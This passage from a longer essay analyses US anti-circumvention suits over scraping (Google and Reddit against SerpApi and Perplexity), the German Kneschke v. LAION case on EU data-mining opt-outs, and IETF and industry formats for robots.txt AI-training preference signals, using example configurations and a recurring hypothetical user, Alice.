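The rulings differ first because Google and Reddit described search results differently. Google called its results compilations of publicly available information, often accompanied by a panel that "may contain some copyrighted content". Gonzalez Rogers accepted that description, found that section 1201 does not protect results pages containing no copyrighted work, and dismissed that part of the case for good, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. Reddit argued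 that the snippets themselves were copyrighted. Engelmayer accepted that some could be, because the rule against copyrighting short phrases applies to names, titles and slogans of a few words, and these snippets ran to several sentences, according to Loeb & Loeb.

Google could have made the same argument about ordinary snippets, but to win, it would have had to make the awkward admission in court that its pages are full of other people's copyrighted writing, which it collected in bulk. "They have talked themselves into a little bit of a corner," Meredith Rose of the non-profit Public Knowledge told the news site Ars Technica. Reddit doesn't have this problem because it gets its posts from the people who write them.

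The other difference is whether the copyright owners authorised the barrier. Section 1201 covers a barrier only if it operates with the authority of whoever owns the works behind it, and Google does not own the pictures in its panels. Google said it had licences to display them and asked the court to infer that the owners had also approved SearchGuard. Gonzalez Rogers declined to infer this without knowing the licences' terms. Reddit had given the New York court more detail, describing specific restrictions on how Google may use Reddit's content and a duty to guard against unauthorised access.

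Engelmayer found that enough, and held that the owners only had to authorise access control broadly, not approve SearchGuard in particular. Suppose Alice writes a post. The user agreement gives Reddit rights in it, Reddit's contract requires Google to protect Reddit content, and Google puts up SearchGuard. On this reasoning, Alice has plausibly authorised a barrier she has never heard of, run by a company she may have had no dealings with. The same user agreement lets Reddit license her post to Google and OpenAI for their AI products, so Reddit benefits from her delegated consent in both cases.

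### People may read it, programs may not

SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to something that any human visitor can read. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing the system to facial recognition that opens a front door for residents but not for other visitors. It isn't a very good comparison, since Google admits any stranger who appears to be a person. But SearchGuard still controls access by blocking automated visitors, so his conclusion holds without the comparison.

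Mastodon's and Bluesky's settings give authors no reliable way to say that anyone may read a post but no program may collect it. Under Engelmayer's reasoning in the New York ruling, a website can make that distinction by screening out bots, and a collector that defeats the screening may be breaking the law. A Mastodon administrator who installs a screening program such as Anubis might therefore be in a stronger legal position than one who only edits robots.txt, at least if the server's terms show that its members authorised the screening. The administrator would still have to find the collector and pay for a lawsuit.

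internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that businesses may be better placed to sue if they clearly document who is allowed to use their data, for what purposes, and who is allowed to put up barriers to protect it. Reddit can do this more easily than a volunteer who runs a server for three hundred people.

Buying the scraping tool from somebody else may not protect an AI company either. Engelmayer held that SerpApi could be liable for supplying the tool and Perplexity for using it, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set up the searches and ran them itself. But the judge dismissed Reddit's claim under a separate provision of section 1201, which covers tools that defeat measures protecting a copyright owner's rights, such as a measure that prevents copying. He did so because SearchGuard controls who can access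 the text and has no effect on what they do with it afterwards. If a collector obtains a post without defeating any barrier, section 1201 does not stop it from training on the post.

These preliminary rulings matter so much partly because the possible penalties are so large. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, a range better suited to someone selling cracked DVDs than to a company that sends hundreds of millions of searches a day. SerpApi calculated that the minimum, applied to Google's own count, would come to $7.06 trillion. No court will award that much, but a defendant with a few million dollars in revenue might well settle long before anyone works out the right amount.

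### Google's second attempt

Google filed a narrower complaint on 10 August 2026. It dropped its earlier examples from Google Shopping and Google Maps and focused on material it licenses from others. To show that its owners had authorised SearchGuard, Google cited its agreement with Reddit, agreements with two unnamed companies, and its own privacy policy. SerpApi replied that Google had neither filed the agreements nor quoted their operative terms, according to Rijo's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (2026).

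Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 29 September and dismissed the case again on 9 November. According to Novaknown, the judge rejected all four sources of authority, including the Reddit licence. Google's complaint said that the licence barred Google from enabling others to extract and sell Reddit's content, but the judge did not think this showed that the owners had authorised SearchGuard.

Google's business relationship with Reddit has thus supported a section 1201 claim in New York but not in California. The judges were given different descriptions of that relationship, which may fully explain their disagreement. Engelmayer also considered Reddit's user agreement, which connects Reddit to the people who own the posts. A contract between Google and Reddit can't by itself show what those people agreed to. But the judges may also disagree about how specific an owner's permission has to be,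 and if they do, a higher court will eventually have to settle that question.

Gonzalez Rogers did accept several of Google's arguments that could help other websites: disguising automated searches can be circumvention, supplying the service is enough even without a sale, and an owner's permission doesn't have to be a written contract. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge also did not find SerpApi's scraping lawful. Google had until 30 November to amend its complaint again or have the case permanently dismissed.

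Reddit's New York case is also far from a verdict. The parties are now exchanging evidence, and Engelmayer has decided only that Reddit's allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

### What a Reddit win would give authors

Suppose Alice joins a Reddit support group under a pseudonym, writes about her depression and deletes the post a month later. By then, a licensed AI company and an unlicensed scraper have each copied it. The licensed company's contract requires it to delete its copy. The scraper keeps the post and may not know she deleted it.

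Reddit's interests and Alice's coincide here. If Reddit wins its cases, scraping becomes riskier and more companies will probably take licences that oblige them to respect deletions, a term Alice could never have negotiated on her own. Deleting her post wouldn't undo past training, but a licensee would know to leave it out of its next training run.

Alice's wish to have the post forgotten also mattered somewhat in New York, where her exposure helped Reddit show that it had been injured itself. Engelmayer accepted that getting around users' deletions could harm Reddit's reputation, because people discuss fertility, trauma or addiction more candidly if they know they can delete what they wrote. The judge also wrote that Reddit "epitomizes" the online marketplace for copyrighted works that the law was meant to promote, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs.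 Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). Most of the works Reddit sells, however, belong to its users.

Now suppose Alice leaves her post up but objects to any company training AI on it. A Reddit victory wouldn't give her what she wants, because it would strengthen Reddit's control over who may use the post, and Reddit already licenses posts for AI products. To Alice, licensees differ from scrapers mainly in that they paid Reddit.

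Alice could try suing the scraper herself. As the author she owns the copyright, although she would have to register it first and would probably face a fair use defence. Section 1203 of the same law lets "any person injured" by a violation of section 1201 sue, and both judges read those words broadly enough to cover companies that don't own the works. An author might also qualify if a scraper defeated a barrier to take her post. But Alice would need to know that this had happened, and even Reddit had to plant a test post to catch Perplexity.

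Reddit can also settle its lawsuits without a vote by the users who wrote the posts. Anthropic, for example, could settle by paying for a licence like those Google and OpenAI have bought. Anthropic would then probably promise to delete any posts that users delete from Reddit, but it could train on the rest with Reddit's permission.

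## Kneschke v. LAION: the European right to opt out of data mining

Reddit's lawsuits rely on barriers and contracts because American law has so far given little weight to a plain request to stay away. Under European copyright law, however, a company may infringe copyright if it copies a work for data mining after the author has refused in the right form, even if nothing blocked its crawler. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin, has been arguing in the German courts about what the right form is.

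### What Article 4 allows

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including a commercial AI developer, copy it for text and data mining. The directive defines mining as any automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The permission does not apply if the rightholder, usually the author or someone who has acquired the author's rights, has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner. For content on the open web, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example.

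Bluesky's proposal let each collector decide how to treat users who had stated no preference. Article 4 settles the question in the collector's favour, because authors who want to opt out must expressly reserve their rights.

Article 3 lets research organisations mine works for scientific research whether or not the author objects. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, notes that the directive bars contracts from overriding Article 3 but not Article 4, so a website's terms may also exclude commercial mining. A site that relies on its terms may then have difficulty showing that a crawler's operator agreed to them, as Reddit does with Anthropic.

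Each member state had to write these rules into its own law, and the wording varies. Lawenda compares five countries. In Germany, a reservation for a work on the web takes effect only if it is machine-readable. Polish law requires a machine-readable format together with metadata, while the Czech and Hungarian texts require machine-readable means or form. The Slovak text doesn't require any particular form, although courts have to read it in line with the directive. A written objection that isn't machine-readable might therefore have a better chance in Slovakia than in Germany.

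### The photograph on the agency's website

LAION is a non-profit association in Hamburg that publishes free datasets for AI. The dataset in dispute has 5.85 billion entries, each with the web address of an image and a description of it. *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a court press release translated by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, describes how LAION made the dataset. LAION took addresses and descriptions from an existing American dataset, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each description matched its image. It discarded the poor matches and published the remaining addresses and descriptions without the images.

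In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of one of Kneschke's photographs from the website of Bigstock, an agency that distributed it. The site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the prohibition appeared in the terms of service and in the site's source code. A program that loaded the page could therefore have received the prohibition, but as an ordinary sentence rather than an instruction in a standard format.

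Kneschke sued over LAION's download, not over any model that other people later trained with the dataset. The German courts have therefore had to rule only on an early step in making an AI model from online pictures.

### Is an ordinary sentence machine-readable?

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. The judges held that LAION was doing research, so they did not need to decide whether the general exception for data mining also covered the download. But they remarked in passing that a reservation in ordinary language may be machine-readable. *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), an annotation of the judgment in a Dutch copyright journal, records a second side remark, about reservations made by a licensee such as Kneschke's agency.

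The first remark is appealing because a company whose software can summarise a contract can't easily claim that it can't understand a sentence banning bots. The AI Act strengthens this argument because it requires developers of general-purpose models to find reservations with "state-of-the-art technologies", which arguably include language models.

The objection to counting refusals written in ordinary language is that a crawler visits billions of pages, and site owners phrase their refusals in many ways. A collector can easily check a robots.txt file and get the same result every time. If any sentence on any page might count as an opt-out, the collector has to find it, decide whether it covers data mining, and hope that a judge would agree. That burden would also fall on volunteers and small companies.

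The legal scholar João Pedro Quintais, whom Lawenda quotes, calls the Regional Court's view "contrary to Recital 18", a passage in the directive's preamble. Under the recital, only machine-readable means are appropriate for content on the open web. But it lists a website's terms and conditions, which are usually written in natural language, among those means, so both sides can cite it.

Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. This time the judges did rule on the general exception, and held that it covered LAION's download, according to the press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). They reasoned that checking whether a picture matched its description generated information and was therefore data mining, whether or not later training would count as mining too.

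The judges accepted that the agency's refusal counted as Kneschke's own. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* reports that they also read the clause as covering automated downloads. The clause failed because Kneschke had not shown that a sentence in ordinary language was machine-readable in the second half of 2021, when LAION copied the picture.

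heise online's *AI Training* reported the outcome as meaning that plain language is not sufficient. That is right for 2021, but the ruling leaves room for a different answer about a download made today. The judges described the point as disputed and the requirement as open to any technology, and they listed robots.txt and a newer format, the TDM Reservation Protocol, among the forms under discussion. Reading software has improved enormously since LAION made its copy. A photographer who sued over a 2026 download could show that many ordinary programs now understand such a clause.

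But if the form of an opt-out is judged by the technology of the day, the same sentence could have no effect when it goes online and become binding a few years later. Neither the author nor the collector would know exactly when it became binding.

### The research exception

The appeal judges also agreed that LAION could rely on the research exception. In their view, creating the dataset was applied research because it was a methodical, verifiable process aimed at gaining knowledge later. Commercial AI companies could use the dataset, but none had a decisive influence over LAION.

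This part of the ruling is worse for authors than the part about opt-outs written in ordinary language. Even if Bigstock had blocked every crawler in its robots.txt file, LAION would still have won, because Article 3 does not let rightsholders opt out of data mining for scientific research.

The damage is smaller for pictures than for posts because LAION published links, so a company that wants to train on the photographs has to download them itself. That copying needs its own legal basis, and if the company relies on Article 4, it has to respect any valid reservation. A dataset of social media posts usually contains the posts themselves. A company that downloads one also makes a copy, but it never visits the original sites, where it might have seen the reservations. Van Strien's dataset of a million Bluesky posts was of this kind, as are most collections of web text.

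Articles 3 and 4 allow the copying of works for analysis, but not their publication. A research group that wants to put the posts it has mined online for anyone to download needs a separate justification.

### Waiting for Karlsruhe and Luxembourg

The Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe, Germany's highest court for such disputes, heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report, the two sides disagreed about whether LAION had mined data at all. Kneschke's lawyer said it had not, because mining means evaluating large quantities and LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, which left the question of whether an exception justified it.

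The judges had not ruled by early December. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for a decision. That decision may not end the case because, according to Koch, the judges would have to refer any open question about the directive to the Court of Justice of the EU.

The Court of Justice of the European Union already has a case about AI training before it, though it may not rule on that subject. A Hungarian operator of news sites, Like Company, sued Google, alleging that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training a language model involves copying and, if so, whether Article 4 allows it.

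Advocate General Szpunar gave the judges independent advice on the case on 3 November (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He advised them to declare the training questions inadmissible, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. Training was also not an "online use" of a press publication, and the special right of press publishers covers only online use.

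Szpunar discussed training anyway, for completeness, and concluded that Article 4 usually permits it. Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) adds that the permission depends on lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that look up articles to answer questions. Their providers may infringe the publishers' right if the chatbot gets past a paywall or a block on scraping, or if its answers repeat an article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't bind the judges, though they often follow such advice, and that they had not set a date for judgment. Szpunar also warned that some of the opinion's views on hypothetical points were provisional.

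In November 2025, a Munich court had read the data mining exception more narrowly in a case about song lyrics. Its judgment (Gesetze Bayern, 2025) applies the exception to assembling training data but not to the training itself. If other courts follow Munich, a developer may need permission to train on a work even if its author never opted out. If they follow Szpunar, opting out will be the main way for European authors to refuse commercial training under copyright law, so it will matter a great deal whether ordinary people can do it.

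Thibault Schrepel, a competition scholar, doubts that even publishers can opt out effectively. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), he argues that Szpunar's opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. He proposes asking whether the weaker side has "a means of saying no that is actually effective". Someone who posts photographs for three hundred followers is in a much weaker position than a news company.

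### Robots.txt in Amsterdam and Budapest

A reservation in robots.txt avoids the argument over whether ordinary language counts as machine-readable, because the file is meant to be read by machines. Courts have still reached different conclusions about such reservations.

In October 2024, the District Court of Amsterdam decided a dispute between the publisher DPG Media and HowardsHome, which ran a news monitoring service. The court found that the publisher's robots.txt file was not a sufficient opt-out because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. Two months later, in a case about a search engine that had indexed a website, the Budapest Court of Appeal held that a robots.txt file can count as a machine-readable objection.

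The two rulings Lawenda describes are compatible. The Hungarian judges accepted the file as a form of objection. The Dutch judges found that a file listing only a few AI crawlers did not express a general refusal of data mining. An operator who wants to reserve the right against everyone therefore takes a risk by listing only GPTBot and a few others. Blocking all crawlers would be a safer reservation, but the block would also apply to ordinary search engines, and most sites want visitors from those.

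The AI Act refers to these reservations but does not specify what form they must take. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations made under Article 4. The duty falls on model developers, so making a dataset, as LAION did, or uploading one, as van Strien did, would not by itself have created it.

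A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the duty. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. The Code also says that signing doesn't prove compliance with copyright law, and that reservations made by appropriate means other than robots.txt remain effective.

An official list of accepted formats would remove much of this uncertainty. From 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, the European Commission consulted the public on formats for reserving rights. By October 2026 it had not published a list.

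### "No AI" in a profile

Suppose Alice posts her own photographs publicly on a small German fediverse server that has no robots.txt file. She has written "no AI" in her profile, and a company copies her photographs to train an image generator.

Alice owns the copyright in the photographs. The Hamburg judges considered even the preview on Bigstock's website lawfully accessible, so by their reasoning the company had lawful access to her photographs. The company may therefore rely on Article 4 unless "no AI" is a valid reservation.

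Alice would have a better case than Kneschke because her evidence would concern present-day software, which can easily read the words "No AI". But she would also face a difficulty that he did not, because the phrase is vague. She may have meant that nobody should train on her pictures, that nobody should edit them with AI, or that she doesn't use AI to make them. A fuller sentence, such as "I reserve all rights to text and data mining, including AI training", would be much harder to misread.

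The other difficulty is that Alice wrote her reservation in her profile. LAION worked from a list of image addresses, and a collector that does the same with Alice's pictures requests each image file directly and never opens her profile. A reservation two clicks away from the picture is a weak example of machine-readable means, even if software can understand its wording, though a judge might say that a careful collector should check the profile.

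A refusal in robots.txt would be easier for the collector to find than one in Alice's profile, and a court would more readily accept it. But only the server's administrator can write that file, even though the directive gives the right to refuse to Alice. Her posts also reach other servers with her profile text but without the robots.txt file.

### When a platform refuses for its users

Suppose Alice's administrator adds a robots.txt file that blocks all AI crawlers. Whether that counts as Alice's refusal depends on how far the Hamburg appeal ruling extends. The judges attributed the agency's reservation to Kneschke because he had used the agency to make money from his pictures and it was his licensee under a contract. Alice's server also has some kind of licence, since it needs her permission to display her photographs and send them to other servers. But it doesn't sell them for her, and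 she may never have thought of the administrator as her representative. The analogy between the server and the agency is reasonable, but no court in these cases has tested it.

Administrators could make it stronger by adding a sentence to their terms that asks members to authorise the server to refuse data mining on their behalf, and by saying where members can object. The collecting society in the Munich case, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, took a similar step in May 2022, when it changed its members' contract so that it had the authority to declare reservations for them. It then required companies that license its music for the internet to declare a reservation too.

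An opt-out that a software company sets by default is a harder case. Some website platforms write one into the robots.txt files of thousands of customers who may not know it is there. Lawenda considers it legally open whether such a default is the rightholder's decision. A collector could argue that an opt-out the rightholder did not choose is not an express reservation. That argument seems weak where the rightholder would have opted out if asked, but neither the collector nor the platform can know which rightholders would have done so.

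Delegation can also work against an author. A large platform could use a reservation the way Reddit uses its barriers, to keep out everyone except the companies that pay. If the platform publishes no reservation, Alice again has to rely on her profile.

### Posts too short for copyright

Article 4 gives Alice a right to refuse only because copyright protects her photographs. Many posts are not protected. EU copyright covers text only if it expresses its author's own intellectual creation, which "Happy birthday!" and "the train is late again" do not. The law sets no minimum length. In *Infopaq*, a 2009 case about newspaper extracts, the Court of Justice held that eleven consecutive words could be enough if they showed the author's creativity. A good joke might therefore be protected even though a longer, routine complaint about a parcel would not be.

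If copyright doesn't protect a post, a collector needs no exception to copy it, and its author has no rights to reserve. A site could still use robots.txt to ask collectors not to copy the post, but ignoring that request would not infringe the author's copyright. Nobody can sort billions of posts by originality, so a cautious developer would probably apply a site's reservation to everything on it. The reservation would then also benefit people whose posts are too short to be protected, but only for as long as developers find it easier to be cautious.

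The platform may also have a right to opt out. EU law separately protects databases whose makers have invested substantially in collecting or presenting the contents, and Article 4 lets those makers opt out of data mining too. A company with ten million one-line posts that copyright does not protect might therefore be able to refuse mining of the collection, even though the people who wrote the posts could not refuse mining of their own.

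Originality is also a poor guide to what people want to keep control of. Copyright fully protects a photographer's picture of a bridge, but it probably doesn't protect the post "My biopsy came back positive" at all, because almost anyone would put it that way. The person who posted it would have to rely on data protection law, which doesn't require originality.

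## The search for a standard AI opt-out signal

Authors in Europe can refuse commercial data mining of their online work if they do so in a machine-readable form, but the European Commission has not published a list of the forms that qualify. The AI Preferences working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the organisation that standardised robots.txt, has been trying to design a standard opt-out signal since January 2025.

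Robots.txt lets a site allow or refuse particular crawlers, but most people want to allow or refuse particular uses of their content. One file also covers everyone who posts on a site. The working group divided its work between two documents. One defines a vocabulary of uses that people can allow or refuse, and the other explains how to attach those preferences to a website or a page. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) explains that enforcement is separate and depends on local law. Keller is policy director at the European think tank Open Future and co-edits the vocabulary.

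### From three categories to two

The group's first draft, Keller and Thomson's *Proposal for an Opt-Out Vocabulary* (2025), had three categories. The widest was text and data mining, as EU copyright law defines it. AI training was a subset of that, and generative AI training was a subset of AI training. Anyone who refused the widest category refused all three. The draft did not cover search, since site owners could already control it through robots.txt.

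By the IETF's July 2025 draft, the number of categories had risen to five, including search and "AI use", which meant using content in a model that a company had already trained. The September version, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2025), dropped AI use. After two contentious meetings, in Zurich and Montreal, the group's chairs removed more of the disputed categories, leaving only training and search.

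The August 2026 draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), still had the training and search categories. It defines training as using content to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content, which is close to the narrowest category of 2025. It defines search as selecting material and directing people to it, with a link to the original and no summaries.

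| What a collector does with the post | Category in May 2025 | Category in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a chatbot on it | Generative AI training | Training |
| Trains a program that only sorts posts, for example by signs of depression | AI training | None |
| Checks whether its photo matches its caption, as LAION did | Text and data mining | None |
| Lists it in search results with a link | Outside the vocabulary | Search |
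| Summarises it in a chatbot's answer | Unclear | None |

Someone who refuses training under the August draft has therefore not refused the depression detector, which many people would find more alarming than a chatbot. Allowing search also lets a search engine train models on the post, as long as it uses the models and their outputs only for search.

### Silence, mistakes and conflicts

A preference in the August draft is a short line of text:

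```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

The letters stand for no and yes. Anything the line leaves out counts as "unknown", and Keller and Thomson set no default for it. Bluesky's Proposal 0008 similarly leaves unanswered questions "undefined". A worldwide default would be hard to choose because copyright law treats a missing preference differently from country to country. Where the law doesn't settle the question, the collector again decides how to treat a missing preference.

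A preference written incorrectly also counts as no preference. The format allows only lower-case labels, so an administrator who types "Train-AI=n" leaves the server's preference "unknown". A collector that treats "unknown" as permission could then train on everything on that server and still comply with the specification.

Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, describe two ways to attach the line. A server can send it as a header, a piece of information that accompanies a page without appearing on it:

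```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The operator can also put it in robots.txt, with exceptions for parts of the site:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /ai-ok/ train-ai=y
```

With these rules, a site operator lets every crawler fetch every page but asks collectors to train only on pages whose addresses begin with /ai-ok/. If more than one rule matches a page's address, the rule with the longest matching path applies. The operator can still set different terms for a named crawler in a separate group of rules.

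In *Priority conflict between HTTP Header and Robots.txt in draft-ietf-aipref-attach*, a newcomer to the group's mailing list asked what a crawler should do if the HTTP header and robots.txt disagree. Under the vocabulary draft, a refusal overrides a permission unless the parties have another way to settle the conflict, such as a contract. A licence can therefore override a refusal. Under ordinary robots.txt rules, by contrast, a crawler may fetch the page if "Allow" and "Disallow" tie.

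A crawler follows the robots.txt file in force when it fetches a page. A later refusal takes effect only after the crawler has fetched both the new file and the page again. The Apertus team went further than this draft would require by applying newer refusals to pages crawled earlier.

A preference in robots.txt also doesn't show who made the choice. Keller and Thomson warn that it implies only that the preference came from the server. If the file opts out of training, a collector can't tell whether the server's members asked for that or the administrator decided alone. This may matter in Europe, where the right to refuse belongs to the rightholder.

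### Search, AI answers and future uses

The group has argued most fiercely about AI answers. Publishers wanted a way to opt out of AI summaries, because people who read one may not visit the site. AI developers objected, and so did some public-interest participants, who feared that site owners would gain more control over public material than copyright gives them. A site's opt-out could restrict readers who ask an assistant to summarise a public page, as well as the company that runs the assistant.

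Open Future reported in an August 2025 progress note that some participants called the AI use category too broad and wanted to limit the vocabulary to training. The chairs replied that the group's charter also covered other uses.

People who post on social media have different reasons from publishers to care whether an opt-out signal covers AI answers. Someone who wrote about an illness loses no advertising revenue when a chatbot summarises the post, but the answer may show it to people who would never have found it, possibly with a link to its author. Training blends the same post with billions of others. A vocabulary that covers training but not AI answers may therefore leave out the use that is more harmful to that person.

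Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that artists who consent to training make one permanent choice and have no say in what the model produces later. They would rather have the system check, for each user request, whether the rightholder allows that use. Their case study is music, whose owners are often identifiable. This check would be much harder for a post written under a pseudonym.

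Publishers also wanted to stay in search results while refusing AI uses. According to Keller, companies with both search engines and AI models replied that search now relies so heavily on AI that they could not include sites that refused those uses. The August draft handles this problem fairly well by defining search by what the user sees. A search engine may use any AI internally, provided that its results link to the original pages and any excerpts help people judge whether a result is relevant.

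Site owners can put an instruction called Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep their pages out of Gemini's training and out of answers in the Gemini app, but it doesn't keep them out of AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google Search (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). In January 2026, Keller wrote that sites could avoid a dominant search provider's AI summaries only by leaving its index. By October, Google's help pages listed a "Search generative AI control" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc*), so sites may now have another option.

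The group also disagreed about whether to keep a catch-all category. Supporters of the category pointed out that generative AI had spread before anyone had a way to refuse it, and that a list of named uses will always miss the next one. Opponents thought people would refuse everything, blocking legitimate uses along with those they objected to. Both predictions seem right. Alice might tick "refuse all" because of chatbots and block a study of how rumours spread, which she would have welcomed. But without a catch-all, every new use starts out as "unknown".

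Some participants worried that governments would turn a voluntary standard into law. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to follow robots.txt and "any subsequent version" that the IETF shows to be workable. Keller correctly replies that the vocabulary is not a new version of robots.txt, but the worry is still plausible because the document by Illyes and Thomson would formally update the robots.txt specification if the IETF approved it. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) opposes the group's work on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation that values automated access to public information.

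### The line four AI companies agreed on

The group planned to finish in August 2025, in time for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It missed that deadline and the next one, in August 2026. The attachment draft had expired by July 2026, and Illyes and Thomson renewed it in August, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page and the new draft's date. Another version of the vocabulary followed in September.

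According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), by early November participants had nearly agreed on a definition of training and had provisionally settled most of the definition of search, but they were still arguing about AI answers. They had revised the training and search definitions after meeting in person at the end of August.

On 30 October, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support a simpler signal. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes an ordinary robots.txt entry with a use where the crawler's name would normally go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

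```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

No crawler has that name. A company that supports the signal takes the entry to mean that the site refuses training on everything except the press kit, whichever crawler the company uses. Site operators would no longer have to track the names of these companies' crawlers. Many crawlers can already read the entry because it uses existing robots.txt syntax, which Cooper considers its main advantage over the group's own format.

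Kelley works at Anthropic. The draft has no official standing; anyone may submit one, and the IETF receives more than a thousand a year. Cooper expects the lack of standing to matter little if the biggest companies follow the signal and site owners adopt it. Microsoft plans to start following the signal on 1 February 2027, and Google early that year. Anthropic has begun work on supporting it but has not given a date, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months". OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and says its existing crawler controls will continue to apply.

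The signal covers only training. Cooper regrets that Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the whole web search market, did not add a matching signal for search, so that a site could easily allow one and refuse the other. The companies also don't give the training signal exactly the same meaning. At Google, according to Rijo, it will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, so a site can't use it to refuse training and still get links from Gemini.

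### The rival formats

Other organisations developed their own signals without waiting for the IETF. In September 2025 Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, published Content Signals, an addition to robots.txt. It has three labels: `search`, `ai-input` for AI answers, and `ai-train`. One of these covers the category that the IETF group could not agree on.

Cloudflare can also block crawlers, and in January 2026 it was testing a system that charges them for access. Blocking gives its customers much more power than a robots.txt file alone, but it works only when a crawler requests a page. If a site allows a crawler for search, Cloudflare can't see whether the crawler's operator later trains a model on the pages it fetched.

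Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site publish licensing and payment terms that programs can read. Its designers first borrowed categories from the IETF draft and later switched to Cloudflare's. By the end of 2025, RSL had the widest vocabulary of those Keller compared, including categories for adding material to an AI system's search index and for all AI uses together.

Keller objects to putting business terms into the signal. A preference leaves the law as it is, but a price list implies that using a program to read a public page is something to negotiate. Negotiation suits organisations with the staff to manage licences and payments. Publishers can reasonably answer that they earn nothing from a refusal, and that a stated price gives developers a lawful way to get the material. Their argument is weaker for social media, because the site would set the price and collect the money for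 posts that its users own. The IETF drafts leave payment to separate contracts.

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) predates the boom in generative AI. Its designers wanted a way to reserve all text and data mining rights under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive, so its basic signal has no separate category for AI training, though a site can link to a more detailed policy. Creative Commons, the non-profit known for its open licences, has proposed CC signals, which would let the manager of a collection allow AI use on conditions such as giving credit. Hutiri and colleagues list no technical means of attaching CC signals.

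Two unrelated proposals share the name ai.txt. The company Spawning offered one, which no longer exists. The other, a 2025 research proposal by Li and colleagues, lets a site set rules for particular actions, such as training on a text, rephrasing it or translating it.

| Format | What it can express | Sample line | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF drafts | Training, search | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` | None built in |
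| Four-company signal | Training | `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training` | The companies' promises |
| Content Signals | Training, AI answers, search | `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` | Blocking, for Cloudflare's customers |
| TDMRep | All data mining, or a custom policy | `tdm-reservation: 1` | European copyright law, where it applies |
| RSL | Many uses, with prices and licence terms | `License: https://example.social/license.xml` | Contracts, and blocking where the host supports it |
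| CC signals | Conditions on AI use | None | None built in |
| ai.txt (Li and colleagues) | Training and many specific actions | None | None built in |

Content Signals and RSL also include wording that declares any restriction a reservation under Article 4. A court would still have to decide whether the reservation is valid.

Keller doesn't think these formats will merge, and recommends agreeing on a shared vocabulary so that programs can translate between them. This would help, but a translation can only carry over what both formats can express. Cloudflare's `ai-train` isn't limited to generative models, so converting it to the August draft's narrower `train-ai` drops the refusal that covered the depression detector. Converting `tdm-reservation: 1` loses even more.

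### Two members of one server

Suppose Alice and Dan both post publicly on a server called example.social. Alice does not want AI trained on her posts, but Dan, who writes about repairing old sewing machines, would like chatbots trained on his. Their administrator wants to respect both wishes.

With the IETF format, the administrator can add two lines to robots.txt:

```
Content-Usage: /@alice/ train-ai=n
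Content-Usage: /@dan/ train-ai=y
```

The slash after each name is needed because the rules match the beginning of an address, so without it, Alice's refusal would also cover a member called @alice2. The four-company signal can make the same distinction with one "Disallow" line and one "Allow" line.

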